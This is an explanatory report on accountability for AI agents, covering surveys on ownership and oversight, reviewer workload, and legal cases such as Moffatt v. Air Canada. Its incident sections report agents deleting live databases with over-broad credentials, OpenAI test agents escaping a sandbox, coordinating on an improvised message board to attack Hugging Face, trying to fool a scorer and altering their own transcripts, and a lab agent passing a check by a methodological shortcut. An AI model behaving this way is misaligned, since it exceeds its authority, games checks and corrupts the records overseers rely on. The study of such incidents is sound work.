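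Elsayed and Jones also describe a disagreement over who should answer for an agent. They write that regulators want the deployer to be responsible rather than the company that supplied the model, while practitioners reply that a deployer can hardly watch every agent and every decision. Both may be right, because a company that cannot supervise 1,000 agents still chose to run them, and a forum can ask it to justify that choice even if nobody could have caught a particular mistake. The practitioners have a better case against a vendor whose product does not let them see which agents exist or what those agents have done.

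### How common agents and owners are

McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, publishes the best-known figures on adoption. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. The respondents came from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%.

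A company counts towards the 40% if it is scaling agents in at least one business function. Across the whole sample, no function had a higher rate of scaling than IT, at 12%. So the figure does not mean that agents do much of the work at two-fifths of large companies. Of the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 44% were top executives, who may know that their company has agents without knowing who checks them. Executives and senior managers were less likely than middle managers and other staff to report strains from AI, such as stress or pressure to take on more work (31% against 47%).

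Most figures on ownership come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that runs surveys for security companies. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey that asked 228 IT and security professionals who is responsible at their organisation when an agent does something unintended.

| Who is responsible | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
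| Security or IT | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 25% |
| Business or product owner | 18% |
| Several teams together | 9% |
| The person who started the task | 6% |
| Not sure | 15% |

Only 18% chose the part of the company that best understands the work. Since every respondent worked in IT or security, they may have overstated the role of their own departments. The answers also refer mostly to teams, so they don't show how many agents have a named person as owner.

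Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), makes one result sound worse than it was. Its 68% figure covers everyone except the 32% who could distinguish the two "very clearly", so it would include a company that could tell them apart fairly well.

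Small differences in wording can produce large differences in survey results. In Baron's survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to their context or to whoever started them. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, only 28% could reliably trace actions to a person or system across all their environments. That is close to the 25% of Baron's respondents who agreed strongly. About a quarter of organisations seem confident that they can trace an agent's actions, and many more think they probably could.

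Figures on harm vary too. In one Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), 65% of respondents reported an incident related to agents in the past year. In another of its surveys, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent. According to The Paypers, the security company Token Security commissioned the first survey, which had 418 respondents. Zenity, also a security company, was a partner in the second, which had 445. Neither percentage measures how serious the incidents were.

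### A named owner for each agent

If each agent has one named person responsible for it, a forum at least knows whom to ask. Companies had trouble assigning responsibility for AI before agents arrived. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), which drew on interviews from late 2019, found that work on responsible AI was neglected because people were unsure whose job it was.

ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, in which a third of 2,025 office workers in the US and UK did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. The article links this to a Wharton finding that a third of enterprises have no individual role accountable for AI. These are different gaps, because a company can appoint a chief AI officer and still have a clerk who does not know whom to contact about a wrong refund.

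An owner's ability to oversee an agent depends on the information and controls she is given. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that an overseer needs to know what an agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control it, and step in before a failure becomes serious. They found that builders tend to provide ways to step in, such as approval prompts, but neglect the knowledge and visibility a person needs to decide when to use them.

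Their fieldwork took place in a biology laboratory where scientists tested agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

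An owner who sees only results would have approved that work. The shop's manager might see that refunds came to their usual monthly total and conclude that the agent was following the policy. The scientists caught the error because examining agents was their job and they knew how the analysis should be done. A manager with a full day of other work is less likely to catch one, so agent owners in companies will probably notice less than the laboratory's results suggest.

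Passi and Singh therefore advise organisations to decide who can stop an agent, cancel its credentials, inspect its trace, order it to repeat a task or challenge its output, and to treat this work as part of their jobs. The shop manager can lower the refund limit herself, but only an engineer can connect the record of returned parcels, so she needs the authority to demand some of his time.

### One manager and 20 agents

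Technology companies and consultancies expect one person to answer for many agents. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing executive quoted by ITPro, predicted in 2025 the rise of the "agent boss", an employee who builds, delegates to and manages agents. According to Microsoft, 36% of leaders expected their teams to be managing agents within five years. Such forecasts deserve caution, since 32% of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% of the 2026 respondents said it had.

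Suppose a manager answers for 20 agents, each of which takes 200 actions a day. That makes 4,000 actions. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so if she did nothing else, she would have

28,800 ÷ 4,000 = 7.2 seconds per action

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed about 33 seconds per request, even with a prompt that showed the consequences. At that speed, the manager's workload would depend on how many actions she reviewed:

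| Share of actions reviewed | Reviews per day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,000 | 37 hours |
| 10% | 400 | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 2% | 80 | 44 minutes |

Reviewing 2% is feasible, but a random 2% would not protect the company much. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, the agents make four mistakes a day, and she would find about one every 12 or 13 working days, out of about 50 made in that time. She would do better to spend the 44 minutes on actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

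Investigating a mistake takes much longer than judging a request. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour, so a manager who set aside an hour a day could reconstruct two such tasks in that time.

A well-chosen warning sign can save some of this time. The lead researcher in the laboratory checked one analysis by graphing the movement of a fly's left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the lines on the graph did not, something had gone wrong. The shop's manager could spend a minute each morning checking the number of refunds without a returned parcel. This would have caught the problem with the kettle, but not the changed purchase date. The researcher's graph could also miss errors, since it would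 still look normal if an agent attached every label to the wrong video frame.

This manager may be the only person who can answer for any of the 20 agents' work, whereas 20 clerks could each answer for their own cases.

McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* goes further and describes a scenario in which one manager with a small human team directs hundreds of agents. With 200 agents as busy as those in the example, she would have 0.7 seconds per action. McKinsey wants clear accountability, and distinguishes the people who use an agent's output from those who build and adjust it. It expects the two groups to answer separately when people lead the work, and the two kinds of accountability to be combined when agents lead. Combining them at that point is risky because it requires someone who understands both refunds and software, just as people stop seeing the individual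 cases.

### Sign-off by senior staff

A company can also require a senior person's approval. In Baron's survey, 53% of respondents said their organisation used human approval or review for an agent's high-impact or sensitive actions. The person approving or reviewing could be a director or a junior clerk, so the figure does not show how common senior approval is.

Senior sign-off makes most sense before an agent starts work. The shop's head of customer service could take a week to read the test results and refuse to buy the product. She would have enough time and authority to justify her decision later, provided the results were honest. She should review the agent again when its model or permissions change, because her approval covered the earlier version.

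Her signature on individual refunds would be worth less. She has more authority than a clerk to refuse a payment, but she knows less about the case and has less time for it. If she relies on the agent's summary, the approval comes from someone more senior but is based on no better evidence.

Joel Hron, chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells software for professional work, writes in *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* (2026) that lawyers remain accountable while AI systems do more of their work. Lawyers used to choose and read the sources themselves, whereas an agent may lose context between steps or change a statute's meaning by paraphrasing a single word. Hron wants systems to keep a lasting record of where each piece of information came from. This is a vendor's advice, but such a record would help a lawyer check a quotation quickly. It would not show her a relevant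 case that the agent never found.

Executives say they value human oversight, but this does not show how much they provide. In Elsayed and Jones's survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions "highly critical" for trusting agents. About 80% rated automatic blocks on forbidden actions "critical" or "highly critical", the top two ratings. The 40% counts only the top rating, so the figures do not show that executives prefer automatic blocks to human oversight.

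### An inventory and the power to suspend

Nearly all of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees thought a company must start with an inventory that lists which agents exist, where they run, whether they are active and who owns them. Few companies seem to have a current one. In the survey with Strata, 21% kept a real-time inventory, and in the one Token Security commissioned, 82% had unknown agents on their systems. A company can report an unknown agent only after finding signs of it, so the 82% may include some of the companies that looked hardest.

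An inventory gives a forum the name of an agent's owner, but it doesn't give the owner more time or authority. It can also go out of date when she changes jobs. Elsayed and Jones suggest that software should fill in each agent's card, including its permissions and the other systems it uses. Software can copy an owner's name from a database, but somebody still has to ask her whether she knows she owns the agent and accepts the role.

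An owner who can suspend an agent has more control only if the company can stop that agent without disrupting other work. In Baron's survey, 49% said they could limit an agent's access by disabling the identity it uses, and 7% had no clear way to revoke access. Only 29% were very confident that they could revoke it quickly. Respondents could report more than one kind of identity; 36% gave agents their own, 43% used shared accounts and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. Disabling a shared account may stop other work that depends on it, and disabling a person's account may prevent that person from working.

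The team that can suspend an agent is often not the team that would notice a problem. Suppose the shop's manager spots a run of bad refunds but has to ask the security team to stop the agent. If the agent pays 200 refunds in an eight-hour day and the security team takes two hours to respond, another 50 go out, worth up to $5,000 under the $100 limit. The manager could act faster with her own off-switch, though she may hesitate to use it unless clerks are available to take over the claims.

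### How record-keeping changes people's work

Owners, inventories and off-switches all depend on records, and keeping records may change how people behave. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. The paper uses "accountability capture" to mean how organisations reshape work so that they can record it, and the effects that follow.

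Of the 100 respondents, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. Some employees became more careful, but 23 respondents said employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described people who altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. This resembles what the shop's agent did when it changed a purchase date to get a refund through, so replacing the agent with a person would not guarantee honest records.

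The survey covered algorithmic systems in general, not just agents. Chappidi and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and most had five years' experience or less. Their answers show that resistance happens, but 23% is only a rough estimate of how often.

Almost half of respondents (47%) said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. An agent's trace could serve the same purpose, because it may show how quickly an overseer approves actions and how often she suspends the agent. If the shop marks its manager down each time she suspends the agent, she will have a reason to leave it running even when she doubts what it is doing.

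Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of such records for monitoring employees. A complete ban would go too far, because a forum must be able to ask an owner why she did not stop an agent. The shop could consult the record when investigating a mistake but keep it out of the owner's routine performance reviews.

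## Incident reports on who answered when agents did harm

Surveys record who people expect to answer for an agent. After an agent has done damage, it is possible to check who actually did. Five questions make such cases easier to compare:

1. Who gave the agent the authority it used?
2. Who could have stopped the action?
3. What record existed?
4. Who explained what happened, and to whom?
5. Who repaired the damage?

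Most of the accounts come from companies that ran the agents or lost data to them, and these companies have reasons to put the blame elsewhere. In some cases, journalists, outside investigators or a parliament have added to a company's account or disputed it.

### Two deletions inside a company's own systems

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to track their cloud-computing costs stopped working in one region. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to the radio station WIXX's summary of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the tool for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and caused by "user error", and that no customers had asked about it. It also denied that a second outage reported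 by the newspaper had happened.

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 25 April 2026, its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent had deleted the company's live database and backups the previous afternoon. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to an account on the blog aggregator bubbles.town, it was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds. To do so, it used a token (a kind of credential) that it found in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data.

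| Question | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the authority? | Engineers let Kiro make changes through a role that allowed too much | PocketOS assigned a task in the test environment, and the token gave access to live data |
| Who could have stopped it? | A second engineer, if Amazon had required a review | Probably nobody, because the deletion needed no confirmation |
| What record existed? | Amazon's internal records | Crane's timeline and the agent's own written account |
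| Who explained it, and to whom? | Amazon, to the press, after the newspaper's report | Crane, to the public, a day later |
| Who repaired it? | Amazon | PocketOS, with some help from its hosting company |

Crane wrote that the agent had "confessed in writing", but an agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence of why it took them.

### User error or a faulty permission

Amazon's fuller explanation was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", which may point to two different people. "User error" suggests that the engineer using Kiro made a mistake. "Misconfigured access controls" means that somebody set up a role (a bundle of permissions) that allowed too much. That could have been the same engineer or a colleague who set up the role months earlier and never saw the change. Amazon's statement does not specify which.

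One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether a careful person in the same position would have avoided the accident. If so, the user is at fault, but if most careful people would have had the same accident, the person who designed the arrangement bears more responsibility.

Amazon's response suggests that the system's design was at fault. Rather than simply telling engineers to take more care, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, so that one person's mistake is no longer enough to cause an outage. An article of unclear origin, republished by the AI Incident Database, claims that engineers typically already needed a colleague's approval for such changes, but that Kiro's changes did not trigger this rule. If the article is right, Amazon had given the agent more freedom than it gave the engineers who used it.

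According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it can do. So somebody may have approved the deletion, or may have set Kiro earlier not to ask. But Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that an approval would not show that this engineer was unusually careless, and blaming only her would make her a moral crumple zone.

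Amazon also called it a coincidence that an AI tool was involved, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made this error, but an agent did. The disagreement is really about likelihood:

expected accidents = number of changes × chance of an accident per change

Suppose people with excessive access delete a live environment once in 100,000 changes, and an agent with the same access does so once in 1,000. Over 10,000 changes, the company should expect 0.1 accidents if people make them and 10 if the agent does, so the same access is a hundred times more dangerous when the agent has it. These rates are invented, and Amazon's statement gives no real ones. Without them, Amazon can show that the accident couldn't have happened without the excessive access, but not that using an agent made it no more likely.

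Crane was himself the user, but he mostly blamed the products. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that he blamed the agent's decision less than the systems around it. Railway, the company that hosted the database, let a single command erase a volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume. Its tokens also had broad permissions across environments. Railway had been encouraging its customers to use coding agents much as Crane did.

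Crane has the better argument about the token, because a careful person would not expect a credential made for web domains to be able to delete a database unless Railway had clearly warned her. Railway could have prevented the deletion with a narrower token or a confirmation step. But PocketOS also bears some blame, because it left a powerful credential where the agent could read it and evidently had no recent copy of the data that it could easily restore. A separate backup would have made the deletion much less harmful.

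Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed the user, and Crane, a customer, blamed what he had bought. Both explanations are partly true, but each draws attention away from whoever gave it. The companies' remedies are useful evidence because they show what each company thought it had to change.

The number of companies involved also affects who has to answer for the harm. Amazon made the agent, ran the service and employed the engineers, so a customer could ask Amazon about all of it. A car-rental company that lost its bookings would first turn to PocketOS, which needed Cursor, Anthropic and Railway to explain parts of what happened.

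Data recovery seems to have depended partly on publicity. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a less reliable source, reports that Crane's post received 4.5 million views and that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion. PocketOS had to rebuild some records by hand. A business whose complaint attracted no attention might have waited longer.

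### Two cases that reached outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit security weaknesses. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents escaped the environment and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

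A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent retrieved non-public data from the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

| Question | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
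|---|---|---|
| Who gave the authority? | OpenAI started the tests but did not intend an attack on another company | OpenAI set the research task but did not intend access to non-public data |
| Who could have stopped it? | OpenAI's staff, who had several warnings | OpenAI, if it had been monitoring the agent in real time |
| What record existed? | Transcripts of the agents' work and the messages they exchanged | OpenAI's records of training and tests |
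| Who explained it, and to whom? | OpenAI, to Hugging Face and the public, with a separate outside report | OpenAI, to the agency that runs the portal and later to parliament |
| Who repaired it? | Each company repaired its own systems | The agency secured its portal |

The agents' messages to one another obscured whether anyone had authorised the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had improvised a message board to leave one another notes. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside its task and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. No person had given the second agent authority to approve the attack. A delegation record like the one Mishra and Sharad propose could have shown this, if the agents could not alter it.

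### Warnings that reached different people

OpenAI had several chances to discover what its agents were doing before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders who later needed it |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents' activity on a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
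| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline and fixed known weaknesses, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Another security alert linked unusual activity to the tests | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the attack on 20 July |

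Two groups at OpenAI had therefore seen a message board before July, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that it existed or what it meant. This is a version of the problem of many hands in which knowledge, as well as decisions, is divided among people. In the shop, a clerk might notice refunds without returned parcels while an engineer notices strange changes to order dates. If the manager hears only that the payment system has been slow, she may reasonably restart the agent.

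The on-call staff may have had an excuse on 27 June. A test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so they could have taken an alert as a sign that the test was working. Whoever wrote the rules for responding to alerts has more to explain, because they could have foreseen that staff would struggle to tell an expected alert from a real one.

OpenAI's two accounts of this failure, both published on 26 August, differ slightly. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses "should" instead of "could". With "should", OpenAI accepts that its response fell short of what it owed others, rather than only describing a missed opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed some warnings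 and failed to act on others.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test, and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The tests on 27 June continued because staff saw no need to stop them. Under the new rule, staff would need a reason to let a severe case continue, and a forum could later ask them for it.

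A 30-minute limit could help with an attack like this one, in which the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several parts. The same limit would not have helped PocketOS, where the damage took nine seconds.

OpenAI also had monitors that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques after learning what had happened.

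OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some protections. It wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, which a safeguard that refused to help with hacking would have hidden. But that reason does not apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

OpenAI could also have used earlier results to identify the tasks where persistent agents were most likely to get stuck, although it could not have predicted this particular attack from them. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

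### An outside investigation with limits

METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do and how they behave, gives a second account of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and over 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

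According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents attacked to find or steal the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents already knew how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. If METR is right, putting the answers out of reach would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

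The record itself may also be unreliable, because at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that agents had altered. METR describes the alterations it saw as small tests but cannot rule out more sophisticated ones it missed. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. In either case, a record is much better evidence if the agent cannot write to it.

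Some agents refused to take part, including one that concluded the activity on the board was "clearly unethical". But METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had spent several hours on the board before the attack quickly joined in. An agent's refusal also achieved less than a human clerk's might have, because OpenAI was not running the monitors that could have alerted a person to it.

METR had much more freedom to investigate the agents than to investigate the people who ran them. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. METR therefore had no mandate to judge the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, even though that judgment is one of the most important for accountability.

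OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

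METR was a weak forum by Bovens's definition. It could ask questions and publish what it found, but OpenAI helped set the questions and METR could not impose consequences. Its work is still valuable, because anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have had a less accurate idea of the agents' motives.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. The prompt is the clearest statement of what OpenAI's staff authorised, and without it, readers must trust OpenAI's description of the task.

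Hugging Face had to do much of the early work without this information. It detected and contained the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, but it could not identify the company that owed it an explanation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement by the time OpenAI knew. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

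### Twelve weeks before anyone told Australia

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only after the attack on Hugging Face led it to search its old records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government released on 23 November at a senator's request. In Australian time, the delays were:

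| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | The breach went unnoticed until a review at OpenAI, which had documented it by 12 August |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the Australian government |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 10 September onwards | 9 days | The news had yet to reach the Prime Minister's office and national cyber-security officials |

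The first delay was a monitoring failure, since the trace existed but nobody had looked at the relevant part. Reading such records is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models search for similar incidents. Few companies could afford to do this after the fact, so it is more important to decide in advance which actions should trigger an alert.

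The second delay was deliberate: Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. This is reasonable, since an early warning may be incomplete or wrong, but waiting can also make the facts harder to establish, because the affected organisation often has information that the agent's operator lacks. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials its investigators had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. That match helped both companies see that they were dealing with the same attack.

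Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have given notice with partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said OpenAI had emailed a technical inbox instead of contacting ministers because staff saw the breach as a technical situation and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. That may have been a sensible way to get the weakness fixed, but it was a poor way to answer to a government that also had to decide what to tell the public and whether OpenAI should face consequences.

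The government was responsible for the remaining delay. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, found the email during a daily check and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. But its staff also treated the matter as technical at first, and the news took several more days to reach the Prime Minister's office. An organisation that expects others to report harm needs to get those reports to someone with enough authority to ask questions.

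The hearing came closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than anything after the other three incidents. Kwon had to explain OpenAI's conduct, members of parliament questioned him, and the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, but Kwon was senior enough to apologise on the company's behalf and commit it to changes. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, and that it had reported a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

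The consequences are less clear. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It adds that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for this breach. Embarrassment and the prospect of new regulation may still influence OpenAI, but neither compensates anyone or punishes a particular failure.

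At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could decide at the time whether to report such a breach, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November, the government announced plans to make reporting compulsory.

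### Access without authority

Nobody appears to have wanted or authorised the harm in any of the four cases. The access existed for an ordinary purpose, and people had either given it to the agent or left it within the agent's reach. Amazon's engineers needed to change their systems, somebody at PocketOS needed to manage web domains, OpenAI's test agents needed to install software, and its research agent needed to look up public statistics. It is therefore more useful to ask who decided the access was safe to give, and what they checked first, than to ask who authorised the harm.

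This question also applies when a company blames someone else's configuration. Meta blamed a testing partner's misconfiguration for a breach similar to OpenAI's. Even if that is accurate, people can still ask why Meta relied on that partner and whether it checked the arrangement before the test began. As with Amazon's misconfigured role, the faulty setting is only part of the explanation.

In most of these cases, the abilities to explain, prevent and repair the harm were also split between different parties. OpenAI had the records that could explain the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had to contain it. Railway could have prevented the deletion at PocketOS with a confirmation step, but Crane had to deal with the car-rental companies. Services Australia could secure its portal, but did not know an agent had entered until OpenAI told it. Amazon could do all three itself, but its customers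 still got little explanation of who had allowed what.

Naming one accountable owner inside each company would help but would not be enough. The owner of OpenAI's tests would have needed to know what the late-May team saw and have the authority to stop the run. The careful owner in the shop can ask an engineer about a missing record, but someone at Hugging Face or Services Australia would first have needed a way to find out that OpenAI was involved, and then a contact there.

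### Missing rates and missing facts

These four cases cannot show how often agents cause harm. The public learned about them because a newspaper had sources inside Amazon, a founder published his own complaint, a victim noticed an attack, and a company searched its old records. Incidents that nobody noticed, or that a company fixed without disclosing, would be missing. As with the public reports of damaged files, nobody has counted the tasks that went well.

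Larger counts do not solve this problem by themselves. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. According to Information Age, the review that found the Medicare breach covered billions of training and test runs. These figures do not give a failure rate for any particular kind of agent. Dividing one by the other might suggest about one affected organisation for every ten million runs, or fewer, but many of those runs may have had no way to reach an outside organisation, one run could affect several, and the review was still finding cases.

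Rates from an incident can mislead in the other direction. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July, and about 1,200 of them joined the message board. That is a few per cent if the total was around 30,000. These agents were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, and some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce the agents' tendency to compromise its systems more than a hundredfold. Even if that estimate holds, it is little guide to how often a shop's refund agent would change an order date.

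The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log agents' misconduct systematically and to investigate the most serious cases in more depth, ideally with independent researchers. To calculate from these logs how often agents cause harm, companies would also have to record how many times agents did comparable work without causing any.

The companies' accounts omit details, which makes it harder to tell an individual's mistake from a badly designed process. Amazon does not say in its statement who set up the faulty role, what the engineers asked Kiro to do, or whether anyone approved the deletion. OpenAI's account leaves unclear whether the team that saw the message board in May failed to report it or somebody else ignored the report. Governments can leave such gaps too. Australia published the 18 recommendations of its review into the Medicare breach but not the findings behind them, according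 to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

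## Laws and contracts on who answers for an agent

After most of the 2026 incidents, the companies involved chose what to explain and to whom. The law can remove that choice by making a company pay for harm, hand over its records or install controls in advance. Some legal duties concern what a system does, so a company is responsible if its software gives a wrong answer or makes a wrong payment. Others concern how a system is designed, and a company can breach them by leaving out a control even if nobody has been hurt.

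### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

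Moffatt took the case to a body in British Columbia that decides small claims. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to prove five things:

1. The company owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. It made an untrue or misleading statement.
3. It was careless in making the statement.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
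5. The claimant lost something as a result.

Moffatt proved all five. The tickets had cost C$1,630.36 and would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", a phrase many later accounts wrongly attribute to the airline, and called it "a remarkable submission". In the tribunal's view, a chatbot is part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site.

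This duty applies to an action, the misleading statement, so Moffatt did not have to show who had made the chatbot unreliable or how. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. That made the claim easier to win, but it also meant the airline paid without explaining the mistake.

The decision is a modest precedent. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot only gave advice, and Moffatt bought the tickets. It should be easier to hold a company responsible for an action its agent took itself, such as cancelling a booking. But the tribunal based Air Canada's duty on its commercial relationship with Moffatt, and many people harmed by an agent have no relationship with the company that runs it.

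American law reaches a similar result through other rules, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). An influential summary of US agency law treats a computer program as its user's instrument, so a company cannot claim that the program acted on its own behalf. Nearly every state also has a law that allows software to make a binding contract without human review. The law is less settled on how far a consumer's own agent can commit her. A Senate bill, S. 5051, would let people appoint agents to act for them on large online platforms, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill leaves open when such an agent binds its user.

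### Controls before every trade

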